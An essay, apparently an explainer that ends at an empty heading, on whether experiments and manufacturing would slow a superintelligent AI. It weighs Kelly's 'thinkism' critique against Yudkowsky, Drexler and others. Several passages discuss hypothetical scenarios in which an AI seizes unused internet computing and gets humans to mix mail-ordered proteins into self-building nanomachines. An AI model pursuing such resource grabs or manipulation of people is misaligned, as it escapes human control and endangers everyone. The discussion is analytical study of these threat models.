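# Experiments and manufacturing as limits on superintelligent AI

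## The 2008 scenario and the question it raised

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who expect such systems disagree about how fast one could change the material world, for example by curing a disease or building a new kind of machine. Thought inside a computer can in principle go very fast, but cells still take time to divide and a factory still takes years to build. A step like these is a physical bottleneck when it limits the speed of the whole effort.

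In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his site The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that physical bottlenecks would hold back even a superintelligence. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone, without experiments and physical work, can solve problems. He was arguing against a scenario in which an AI goes from its first day of existence to working nanotechnology in less than a week.

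### The intelligence explosion

The scenario rests on an idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could raise its own intelligence, would then find more to improve, and would soon surpass every human mind. He called this the "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with this idea and sets out the aims of the Singularity Institute. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on how to keep such an explosion from ending in catastrophe.

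Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, describes the explosion as a positive feedback cycle: an AI rewrites itself, the new version is better at rewriting, and the cycle repeats until the AI is superintelligent. In a later book chapter, Yudkowsky (2008) compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny difference in one number determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one initial improvement yields about 1,700 in all before the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the process keeps growing until something outside the cycle stops it.

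Two other writers made the idea famous under the name "the Singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, emphasised how little anyone could foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he reported that authors who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead described a trend that would transform every institution and every part of human life in the first half of this century. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises the forecast in *The Singularity Is Far*: by about 2045, advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology would let people leave biology behind and live forever.

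Yudkowsky treats these as separate schools of thought, but Kelly combines them. In his summary, a smarter-than-human AI produces a still smarter one, which rapidly solves the scientific problems in its way, until all technical problems are solved, no later than 2045. If the argument has a weak point, it is the step from building smarter AI to rapidly solving scientific problems. Good's cycle consists mainly of software that improves software. Even if it ran exactly as he imagined, we still wouldn't know how long it would take to learn why a cell ages.

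Whether the cycle would run away at all is a separate, unsettled question. The economist Robin Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and deliberately built tools to help it build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few brilliant ones. Kelly grants the other side more than Hanson does. He thinks nothing in the universe rules out a machine smarter than people and that one may well appear before 2045, so his objection concerns only what happens after the AI exists.

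Parts of the cycle are now real. AI systems have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped to write the code for new AI systems, according to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. But the overnight version has lost most of its supporters. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* allows for an explosion over some months rather than overnight because, much as Kelly argued, experiments and training runs still take time.

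### From protein folding to nanotechnology

Kelly imagines that on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on the web. He then quotes an account of what follows.

Within hours the AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet. A few hours later it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the chain is half of the problem, and DeepMind's AlphaFold later became known for doing this. The AI in the story must also invent chains that fold into shapes nobody has seen and do a given job.

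Next the AI emails rush orders to a dozen commercial laboratories that make peptides, which are short protein chains, and a courier delivers the results two days later. When mixed, the proteins assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound. This device builds more advanced devices, which build others, and the sequence ends with molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines of molecular size that could build things atom by atom. Proteins are a natural first step because living cells already run on molecular machinery and anyone can order proteins without owning a laboratory.

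The source of the passage is uncertain. Kelly credits it to "Singularitans" without naming an author or title. The essay he does name, *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, is his source for a different line, about what humans could solve with hundreds of years to think. The closest text with a clear author is Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). A draft of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, is dated 31 August 2006, so the scenario was probably circulating well before Kelly wrote.

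The chapter follows the same sequence of protein design, mail order, a primitive device that takes instructions through sound, and then better devices, but it differs in ways that matter to the dispute. The AI does not begin by seizing the internet's spare computers (though in the exchange with Hanson, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky does mention an AI that takes over poorly defended computing power). The AI also needs a human helper to receive and mix the deliveries. The whole sequence takes about a week from when the AI can solve protein folding, compared with two or three days in the version in Kelly's essay.

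Yudkowsky also presents the pathway as one he can imagine, says he does not know the shortest one, and warns that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. He argues more generally that a mind thinking a million times faster than a person, which would experience some 19,500 years in each calendar week, would find some quick route, and would try another if one proved closed. Kelly attacks the story as a forecast, which is fair to the passage he quotes but less fair to the chapter as a whole.

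The chapter also gives an early answer to the objection that physical work is slow. Yudkowsky calls it a failure of imagination to suppose that a fast mind must act at the speed of human hands. Molecular interactions take tiny fractions of a second, and he cites calculations by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for molecular arms that would perform more than a million operations a second. The AI would therefore accept a few slow steps to acquire what he calls rapid infrastructure, and physical events could then keep up with its thoughts. The argument is sound only if the slow steps are few, and the chapter offers no evidence on that point.

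### How to count the time

Some simple accounting makes it possible to say exactly where the parties part ways. A round is one cycle of designing an experiment, running it and reading the result before the next can be designed. Round time is the calendar time that one round takes. If thought goes into an account of its own, so that round time covers only the physical part, then

total time = thinking time + (number of rounds × round time).

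A faster mind shrinks the first term, and researchers can shrink the second in three ways. They can shorten each round with quicker instruments or faster tests. They can run more trials side by side, so that the same search takes fewer rounds. This works for forty unrelated candidates, but not when the design of the second depends on how the first failed. Or they can skip some rounds through substitution, which means using reasoning, simulation or existing data in place of an experiment.

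In these terms, the story in Kelly's essay has a few hours of thinking and a single two-day round, because the proteins work the first time. The chapter's scenario takes a week, which is enough for two rounds, since some laboratories at the time advertised delivery in 72 hours. Almost everything remarkable about the scenario comes from needing so few rounds. But the rounds are also short. If nineteen batches failed and the twentieth worked, three-day rounds would add up to two months, which is slower than the story but still extremely fast compared with any real research programme. Kelly takes his examples mostly from ageing and disease, where a single round can last for years, so a long string of failures would take decades.

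Computer scientists have a formula for the case in which only one part of a job gets faster. Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up S as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that is sped up and s is the factor by which it is sped up. As s grows, S approaches 1/(1 − p) and never passes it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of a three-hour shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two of the three hours are spent riding a horse to the store and back. A car goes ten times as fast as the horse, so p is 2/3, s is 10, and S = 1/(1/3 + 1/15) = 2.5. The trip by car takes an hour and twelve minutes, including the same hour in the store. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times as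 fast.

Research has the same structure, with thought in place of travel. A hypothetical project of forty rounds, each with three months of experiment and one month of thought, would take 160 months, or just over thirteen years. The table shows how different improvements would change that time.

| Change | Rounds | Thought (months) | Experiment (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
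| None | 40 | 40 | 120 | 160 | 1 |
| Thought ten times faster | 40 | 4 | 120 | 124 | 1.3 |
| Instant thought | 40 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 1.3 |
| Instant thought, experiments half as long | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 2.7 |
| A quarter of the rounds, thought at its old speed | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 4 |
| A quarter of the rounds, instant thought | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 5.3 |

Once thought is ten times faster, the project takes 124 months, and further gains in thinking speed can save at most four of them. A project that needs only ten rounds finishes in 40 months even if its researchers think no faster than before. Amdahl's law limits the speedup for this project to a factor of 1.33. The last three rows exceed that limit because the law assumes the remaining work is fixed, whereas shorter or fewer experiments reduce it.

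Vinge used the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind that thinks like a human but much faster. He doubted that speed alone amounts to much, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. In the accounting above, weak superintelligence removes the thinking time but still needs all forty rounds. To get from forty to ten, the AI has to choose better experiments or learn more from each result, which depends on the quality of its thought. The illustration assumes that ten rounds would be enough, and someone with a different view could assume thirty-five or one.

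The number of rounds of experiments therefore matters more here than the speed of thought, which gets most of the attention in stories about superintelligence. The parties disagree about how many rounds would be needed. Kelly argues that the rounds will stay many and slow, because the data needed to settle the hard questions don't exist yet and living things take time to produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a very fast mind must sometimes wait, but argue that a good enough reasoner could learn so much from each test, and from existing data, that waiting would constrain it far less than people expect. A later, third position is that AI will greatly speed up science by eliminating some rounds and shortening others, but that the remaining experiments will still set a limit.

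## The case that experiments cannot be hurried

Kelly's short 2008 essay in The Technium argues mostly by example. Kelly's main complaint is that people who expect an instant Singularity confuse intelligence with work. The examples rest on several independent claims, so it is best to assess each one separately.

### What thinking cannot supply

Most of the argument depends on the claim that the scientific literature doesn't contain the answers. Kelly says an AI could read every paper on ageing and still not know how a cell ages, or study every nuclear fission experiment ever run and not have a working fusion reactor a day later. The weak form of this claim is obvious, since nobody expects to find a cure for cancer already printed in a journal. The stronger form is that existing results fit too many explanations. If ten theories of ageing fit the data, a more intelligent reader may see that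 more clearly, but only new data can eliminate nine of them. This claim can be tested field by field, and it fails wherever an AI works out from old data something that researchers thought would require new experiments.

Kelly next claims that experiments on living things take years, months, or at least days. To find out whether a drug lets mice live to the age of four, for example, researchers have to wait four years or find an earlier sign that predicts lifespan. Checking that the sign is reliable also means waiting for mice to live out their lives. Researchers can switch to a shorter-lived organism such as yeast, but then they have to show that the result applies to people.

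Some knowledge also needs large instruments. Kelly's example is particle physics, where he thinks physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. That is too strong. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012 with the collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Theorists had the right answer 48 years early, but they could not show it was right by thought alone. A collider also causes a different kind of delay from a slow cell. It takes years to build but then produces data very quickly, so most of the wait comes before the first result and later rounds can be short.

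Kelly argues that simulation would not avoid these delays. He expects people to simulate a cell one day and to run the simulation fast, but says they will still have to test it at the speed of real cells. When he restated his case in 2017, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he added that a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out, and that a complete model of every molecule in a body would run slower than the body does.

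The novelist Ramez Naam points out in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that chemists would have to solve the Schrödinger equation to model molecules exactly, which is hopeless for systems with more than a few electrons. They use approximations instead, and even the fastest and least accurate of these need about four times as much computation when the number of particles doubles. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, and the problem is still hard. A trillionfold increase lets the fastest methods handle a system a million times larger. Some of the most accurate methods need computation that grows as the seventh power of the system's size, so the same increase lets them handle a system only about fifty times larger. A fast calculation may therefore be wrong, and often only a measurement will reveal the error.

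Models that leave things out can still be accurate, though. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring nearly everything about the Sun and Moon except their sizes, masses and movements. Naam himself notes that engineers simulate bridges accurately without modelling each molecule. Once engineers have tested a model against enough bridges, they can use it on many similar ones without checking it again each time. Kelly's claim about simulation is therefore strongest where nobody yet knows which details matter, as in much of biology.

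Kelly's last claim is that an intelligence has to build prototypes and see them fail, or else it "can have thoughts but not results". Someone must eventually build the finished machine, but Kelly also assumes that early designs won't work and that the designer will learn why only by trying them. That assumption is open to dispute, and the natural way to test it is to measure the hit rate, the share of computed designs that work when people make and test them. If nearly all of an AI's designs for some kind of object worked the first time, Kelly would be wrong about that kind of object.

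### What Kelly concedes and predicts

Kelly has no doubt that a very intelligent machine would speed up research, as ordinary computers already have, and he expects it to ask questions that no human would. He also grants that machines may well surpass people before 2045. In 2008 he wrote that the rate of discovery would "hopefully" rise significantly, and in 2017 he changed "hopefully" to "certainly". He gives no figure for the speed-up in either essay, so it is hard to say how much he disagrees with someone who expects science to go ten times faster.

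His predictions are more definite. He expects "not much" to happen on the day after people recognise a smarter-than-human AI. He predicts no instant discoveries in the first minute, hour, day or year, and no immediate personal nanotechnology, brain upgrades or immortality. He expects other benefits that nobody foresaw, which people will take a long time to appreciate, and he thinks they will call this the Singularity only in hindsight.

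These predictions would be hard to score. Kelly's year starts when people recognise a smarter-than-human AI, and they may never agree on the date. "Instant" is also vague. If an AI found a cure for some cancer eleven months after its arrival, following a hundred experiments, the discovery would fall within the year but would hardly be instant. The prediction about nanotechnology is easier to score, because it depends on whether a machine that builds things atom by atom exists.

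Kelly also tells readers at the start of the essay that they needn't worry about the Singularity in their lifetime, and near the end that "you can relax". Neither claim follows from the absence of instant results. If a superintelligence needed thirty years of experiments to defeat ageing, thinkism would be false, but many of Kelly's readers would still live to see the result. To relax, readers would also have to believe that an AI could do no great harm before the experiments were finished, and Kelly doesn't argue for that.

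Kelly had become a little less relaxed by 2017. His later essay in The Technium describes superhuman AI as a remote but possible threat to human existence and endorses work on giving AI human values. He compares the threat to an asteroid strike, which he thinks deserves some precaution but shouldn't govern policy in general. By then, however, his confidence rested largely on different grounds. He now thought that intelligence has many dimensions, that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase, and that superhuman AI is very unlikely, though not impossible. The 2008 essay is a better test of physical bottlenecks because in it Kelly assumes that a superintelligence exists and considers only what it could do.

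In 2017 Kelly extended the charge of thinkism to the intelligence explosion itself, which he had not challenged in 2008. He argued that inventing new kinds of minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. But experiments on AI mostly run on computers, so the slowness of cells doesn't limit them.

### Allies with arguments of their own

Other writers of the period reached similar conclusions through different arguments. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) objected to extrapolation in *Singular Simplicity*, part of a special report on the Singularity that the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published in June 2008. Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, describes computer chips, but Nordmann complained that Singularitarians extend the same curve to biology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind.

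Nordmann's example is the brain–machine interface, a device that lets people control a computer by thought. Users could send two bits a minute in 2002 and forty, enough for five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts extrapolated the trend and predicted that such devices would match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that users had to concentrate intensely to send each bit. To remove that burden, researchers would have to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain. The measured rate could therefore rise steeply for years and still run into a problem that faster signalling would not solve.

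He makes a similar point about the "lab on a chip", which takes many measurements from one drop of blood. He says nobody could do much with the data without advances in fields such as physiology and pathology, and that doctors already have more physiological information than they can use. This seems to conflict with Kelly's view that medicine has too little data. If the shortage is of understanding, a superintelligence might learn a good deal from existing records. Both men can be right if the plentiful data are of the wrong kind. For example, thousands of blood readings don't show what would happen if a doctor blocked a particular protein in a living patient.

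The physicist Richard Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, wrote for the same special report about whether the promised machines could work at all. He compares the gap between existing nanotechnology and robots that patrol the bloodstream to the gap between a horse and buggy and interplanetary travel, and he doesn't expect anyone to close it within a century. Part of the difficulty is scale. A human cell contains about 10¹⁴ atoms and a pancreas has at least 80 billion cells, so a single molecular arm that placed a million atoms a second would need roughly 250 billion years to build a pancreas. The proposed remedy is to have assemblers build more assemblers. Sixty doublings would turn one assembler into more than 10¹⁸, which together could place all the atoms in a pancreas in seconds. The number of atoms would therefore not be an obstacle for a mature technology, but reaching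 that stage depends on getting a first assembler to work.

Jones accepts that complex assembly at this scale is possible, since living cells do it. He doubts the design Drexler favoured, which uses rigid gears and cogs. According to Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*, he thinks advanced nanotechnology will use "soft" machines that work as biological molecules do. Freitas and Merkle (2008), who advocate the rigid approach, answered in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that several of his objections were well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers".

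*The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a warning that the outer atoms of a very small diamond sphere rearrange themselves into graphite. A commenter replies that adamantane, a ten-carbon fragment of the diamond lattice capped with hydrogen, can melt and recrystallise without turning into graphite. Both statements can be true, since the capped fragment has no bare surface, but neither shows whether a rigid machine with thousands of moving parts would hold together. If Jones is right about rigid machines, faster experiments would only reveal the failure sooner. But the scenario Kelly quotes begins with proteins, which are already soft machines, so the objection applies mainly to its later steps.

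### Whether problems get harder

Kelly says that each experiment is slow. Several other critics say that research gets harder as it advances, a claim Kelly doesn't make. That difficulty would hold back a superintelligence even if experiments were fast.

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. In the central passage, reproduced in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they write that understanding natural systems more deeply takes ever more specialised knowledge and forces scientists to expand their theories in ever more complex ways. They call this effect the "complexity brake", and their main example is the human brain.

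Allen and Greaves used the brake to argue that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that such an AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate one, or an equivalent built from scratch, and progress towards all of these is too slow. AI Impacts comments that the argument has too little support to be evaluated, because it doesn't measure how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that people can model systems they don't understand. He had brain scanning in mind, whereas the AI systems of the following years came from training large neural networks on data. They still support his general point, because their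 builders did not first need a theory of human thought. The brake may still apply in medicine, where training alone can't produce a cure for a disease that doctors don't understand.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and gives figures from two industries. In the 1950s, drug companies won more than forty approvals from the US regulator for each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they won fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law continued only because firms greatly increased their research effort. Stricter rules and larger trials also raise drug companies' costs, so the drug figures probably overstate the effect, and the chip figures are stronger evidence.

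Thorstad thinks a superintelligence would partly escape this slowdown. Human scientists spend more and more of their careers learning what others have already found, and a machine with a vast memory wouldn't have to. That would remove much of the complexity brake as Allen and Greaves describe it, because their account depends on specialised knowledge. But Thorstad argues that the depletion of easy discoveries is a feature of the problems themselves, so it would slow any researcher, human or artificial. He allows that this may not matter much for modest steps beyond present knowledge, but it matters for advances of many orders of magnitude.

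Naam applies the same thought to an AI that redesigns itself. Suppose an AI is twice as intelligent as the team that built it, and the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of the intelligence wanted. Twice the ability then yields a successor only √2 times as intelligent, a gain of about 40 per cent. The next gain is 19 per cent and the one after that 9 per cent. Multiplied together, they come to

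2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2.

The AI approaches a doubling of its intelligence and never exceeds it.

The calculation is correct, but its assumptions are guesses. Naam borrows the square from computational chemistry by analogy and gives no evidence that designing minds is like modelling molecules. The result also depends on how he sets up the problem. The original 2014 version, which the essayist Gwern quotes, used the same square but multiplied the team's intelligence by √2, where the revised version multiplies the AI's. It produced a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as its designer. Hertling's friendly rebuttal, *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compares the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, whose answer depends on a string of probabilities that nobody knows well.

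Naam's other evidence is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, and then used those to design the next ones. Chips improved steadily, but the time per doubling stayed about the same. The example shows that a feedback loop needn't cause runaway growth. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Intel's tools improved with each generation but its engineers still thought at human speed.

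### The number of rounds

Most of Kelly's case is about how long each round of experiments takes. Waiting on slow cells lengthens every round, and waiting for a collider to be built delays the first one, but neither determines how many rounds a better reasoner would need.

Kelly's other claims imply a minimum amount of experimentation, but a low one. Somebody has to run at least one experiment if the literature lacks the answer, and a simulation that needs checking requires a test at the end. Only his claim about failed prototypes requires several rounds, and he bases it on the experience of human inventors without asking how often a far better inventor would fail.

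Kelly says that science needs "tons of experiments", but a laboratory can run thousands of them side by side in a single round. He comes closer to claiming that many successive rounds are needed when he writes that immortality will take many generations of experiments on living organisms. In the 2017 essay he also gives a reason, that experiments produce contradictory data, which call for further experiments. This is his best ground for expecting many rounds, at least in biology. He doesn't separate the contradictions that come from poorly chosen experiments, which a superintelligence might avoid, from those that come from the complexity of living things.

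The evidence that problems get harder doesn't supply the missing number either. Thorstad's figures measure how much money or effort an advance takes, and a field can often handle an increase by doing more work in parallel. By 2014, chipmakers needed eighteen times as much research as in 1971 to sustain the same rate of progress, but for most of that period the number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years.

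## The case that better reasoning needs fewer experiments

Some of Kelly's opponents began arguing about how many experiments are needed long before he wrote. The main opponents accept that a superintelligence would have to run some experiments. They think humans need so many because humans build imprecisely, think slowly and overlook what their data already contain.

### Drexler's engineering machines

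Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of a 1986 book, begins by comparing the speed of brains and electronics. Synapses, the junctions between brain cells, respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches were already a hundred million times faster. Drexler imagines a block of circuitry the size of a coffee mug that works like a brain but a million times faster. It would draw fifteen megawatts and do as much design work in ten seconds as a human engineer does in a year.

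Drexler expects experiments to slow such a machine, "but not so much as one might expect". Engineers test a new alloy because they can't work out how it will behave after ten million bends. Tiny cracks weaken the metal, and their effects depend on details of how it was made. Drexler's assemblers, which would build objects to precise specifications from individual molecules, would avoid such surprises. Designers would then experiment only when that was quicker or cheaper than calculation or, more rarely, when they lacked basic knowledge. Assemblers would also build tiny apparatus in minutes, making it easy to run a million experiments at once.

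All of this assumes that assemblers already exist. Drexler doesn't estimate in the chapter how many experiments it would take to make the first one, which is where Kelly expects the delay. Precise construction also doesn't guarantee predictable behaviour. In his 2006 preface, Drexler welcomes a review of his designs by a committee of the US National Research Council. By his account, the committee found that theorists could calculate things like error rates and operating speeds but could not predict them with confidence, and it called for experiments. The argument also applies only to things people build. Nobody built the human body to a specification, so doctors would still face the kind of hard-to-control material that Drexler hoped to leave behind.

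The later critique *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that some experiments would have to investigate how the physical world works, because nobody knows enough yet to design a new self-replicating machine that works the first time. The post acknowledges that a complex circuit board can work the first time, but the board's designer uses parts that other people have already tested thoroughly, and the first nanomachine would have few such parts.

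### How much a few observations can show

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, a short story from May 2008, is about how much a mind can learn from a little data. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth. The flickering carries one bit a second and stops after about seven weeks, or 4.2 million bits. The sequence nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests that the bits form the rows of a picture. After years of work, two theories remain. Either the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it comes from a grid of cells that change by simple rules. To catch theories that merely fit the data, researchers show bright students an eighth of the picture and check how well their models predict the rest.

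Ten years later a second picture arrives, and its first 128 bits rule out the grid theory. A third forces a major revision of the surviving theory, and from the fifth onwards the pictures look much as expected. The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim. Within three of the senders' days, or half a billion years for the humans, humanity works out their physics, tricks one of them into mixing vials that arrive by post, and has nanomachines. Yudkowsky implies that a superintelligence would be to us what the story's humans are to the senders.

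He concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. In his boldest example, a superintelligence watches a falling apple through a webcam. He says that by the third frame it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not as the hypothesis it considered most likely.

In theory, a reasoner could learn a lot from very little data. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so n bits can at best single out one possibility among 2ⁿ. Twenty ideal bits would pick one from about a million. Yudkowsky's standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer could carry out in full. It considers every hypothesis that a program can express and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of about 2^(−L), so simpler theories start with more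 weight. A commenter on the apple example credits Yudkowsky with estimating that the laws of physics would take only about 500 bits to write down. If so, roughly 500 bits of perfectly relevant evidence could pick them out, and a single webcam image contains millions of bits.

But fewer than 500 of those bits may be relevant. Yudkowsky himself notes that a bit carries no information about something it isn't correlated with. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, written by a computational physicist in 2023, pursues this point. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes them several billion times as hard. No webcam could detect the attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the pull between two balls in his laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance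 and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

The webcam would show only that the apple accelerates downwards. That could be because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship or because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, and either explanation seems simpler than an enormous mass somewhere out of view. Further frames of the same fall add less and less information. The physicist had taken the post's picture of an apple from a computer animation, whose code contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

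Defenders replied that simplicity should decide between theories that fit the data equally well. Newton and Einstein predict practically the same fall for an apple, so the frames favour neither. People find Newton's theory simpler, but Einstein's field equation is also short:

R_μν − ½Rg_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν

The left side describes the geometry of space and time, and T on the right describes the matter and energy in them. A mind used to curved geometry might find this as natural as Newton's law. The physicist granted that general relativity was arguably the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about electromagnetism and light, but said it was not the simplest for a machine with three pictures. The defender who had argued from simplicity declined to defend the three-frame claim itself. Another commenter pointed out that a full hypothesis must also describe the camera, the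 planet and the apple. Describing these probably takes many more bits than stating the laws of physics, so a preference for short descriptions could lead to the wrong laws.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is modest. A mind that considers every short equation will have considered Einstein's before it sees an apple. But having the right theory on a long list doesn't by itself save any experiments, because picking it out still takes evidence against the other theories. Even the geniuses in Yudkowsky's story wait ten years for that evidence. Simplicity is also a better guide to physics than to medicine. The basic laws of physics may fit in 500 bits, but the human genome contains about six billion bits and is the result of a long series of evolutionary accidents, so cells may not age in the simplest way that fits the data.

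### A direct answer to Kelly

*Think Twice* (2013), the fullest direct reply to Kelly, divides the dispute into two questions: how much data a given mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can run faster than people are used to.

The essay's argument about the amount of data draws on inventions that came long after their ingredients were available. Ancient peoples had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. They had lenses more than 2,000 years before anyone built a microscope, and people in India knew of inoculation many centuries before vaccination began in 1796. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator of about 100 BC, had about thirty bronze gears, and nobody made anything as intricate for another 1,400 years. The essay suggests that the only thing missing may have been someone clever enough to put the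 pieces together.

Balloons fit this explanation best, since they need little more than light fabric and a fire. The gears fit it badly because a Greek had already had the idea, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole reason that nobody matched it for so long. The essay acknowledges that the society may have been too small or unstable. Vaccination also needed a new observation, since Edward Jenner built on reports that milkmaids who had caught cowpox didn't get smallpox. The list also includes only inventions whose ingredients turned out to be available, and omits problems on which brilliant people made no progress until someone collected new data.

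The essay also uses a portrait of Napoleon only six pixels by seven, which contains about 168 bits. Half the people in one study recognised him. They already knew his face, and picking one face from a thousand familiar ones takes only ten bits, so most of the information was in their memories. AlphaFold, which supporters of this view often cite, learned from protein structures that experimenters had already measured. The essay suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, but it offers no calculation to support the ratio. The claim is most plausible where the higher intelligence already has a lot of relevant data.

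The essay proposes running experiments faster, more efficiently and in parallel, and choosing better ones. It describes a robot that tests 1,536 compounds in one cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and raises the possibility of warehouses full of such machines. These warehouses would allow many more trials per round, but each round would take as long as before.

Miniature experiments could shorten each round of testing. Instead of dropping weights from the Tower of Pisa, a researcher could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber. Fall time varies with the square root of height, so a drop a million times shorter takes a thousandth of the time. Better sensors would also let researchers use ten cells where they now need a million, but the cells would still take just as long to divide.

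The essay gives two answers to Kelly's point about slow cells. One is that researchers could build chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed, though they would have to check the networks against real cells. The other is that doctors might extend life indefinitely by repairing damage faster than it accumulates, without fully understanding how cells age. This is a good reply to Kelly's example, because doctors have often used treatments that nobody understood, but they still had to try those treatments on patients.

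The essay cites the Second World War as historical evidence that research can speed up. It credits the six years of war with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and its guess is that innovation ran three or four times faster than before. Some of this work began before the war, since by August 1939 Britain had working radar stations and Germany had flown a jet. The essay attributes the acceleration to money, more scientists, harder work and teamwork, all of which an AI could match by gathering resources and copying itself. The war does show that an urgent programme can speed up physical work as well as thought. But most of the Manhattan Project's budget went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, so the atomic bomb is poor evidence that thought can replace physical work.

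*Think Twice* agrees that biology has required millions of experiments and that simulations need physical checks, so it doesn't quite defend the view that Kelly attacked. It also misreads him. It calls the idea that a mind ten million times faster than ours would have a "negligible" effect on science absurd, but Kelly expected a significant effect, only not an instant one.

### Bostrom's fast minds

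The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, reading-group notes on the book, a speed superintelligence thinks as people do but faster, a collective one combines many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do at all.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) gives Bostrom's example of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. A friend drops a teacup, and the fast mind watches it fall for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (From table height, the fall would seem to last closer to one hour.) The example fits Kelly's argument fairly well, since a four-year experiment on mice would feel like 40,000 years at that speed. Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might cope partly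 by being very small or living in a virtual world, though neither would shorten the mouse experiment.

A collective superintelligence is good at work that divides into separate tasks, such as testing many unrelated compounds. A physicist in the discussion below the notes gave an example of why extra minds may not be enough. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, won a Nobel prize and needed little more than a flake on a base with a few wires attached. Within a decade, a publishable experiment could require stacking graphene and boron nitride without a short circuit, placing wires at exact points and then destroying the base underneath. That took much more laboratory skill, which extra thinkers wouldn't automatically supply.

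### How thought can replace tests

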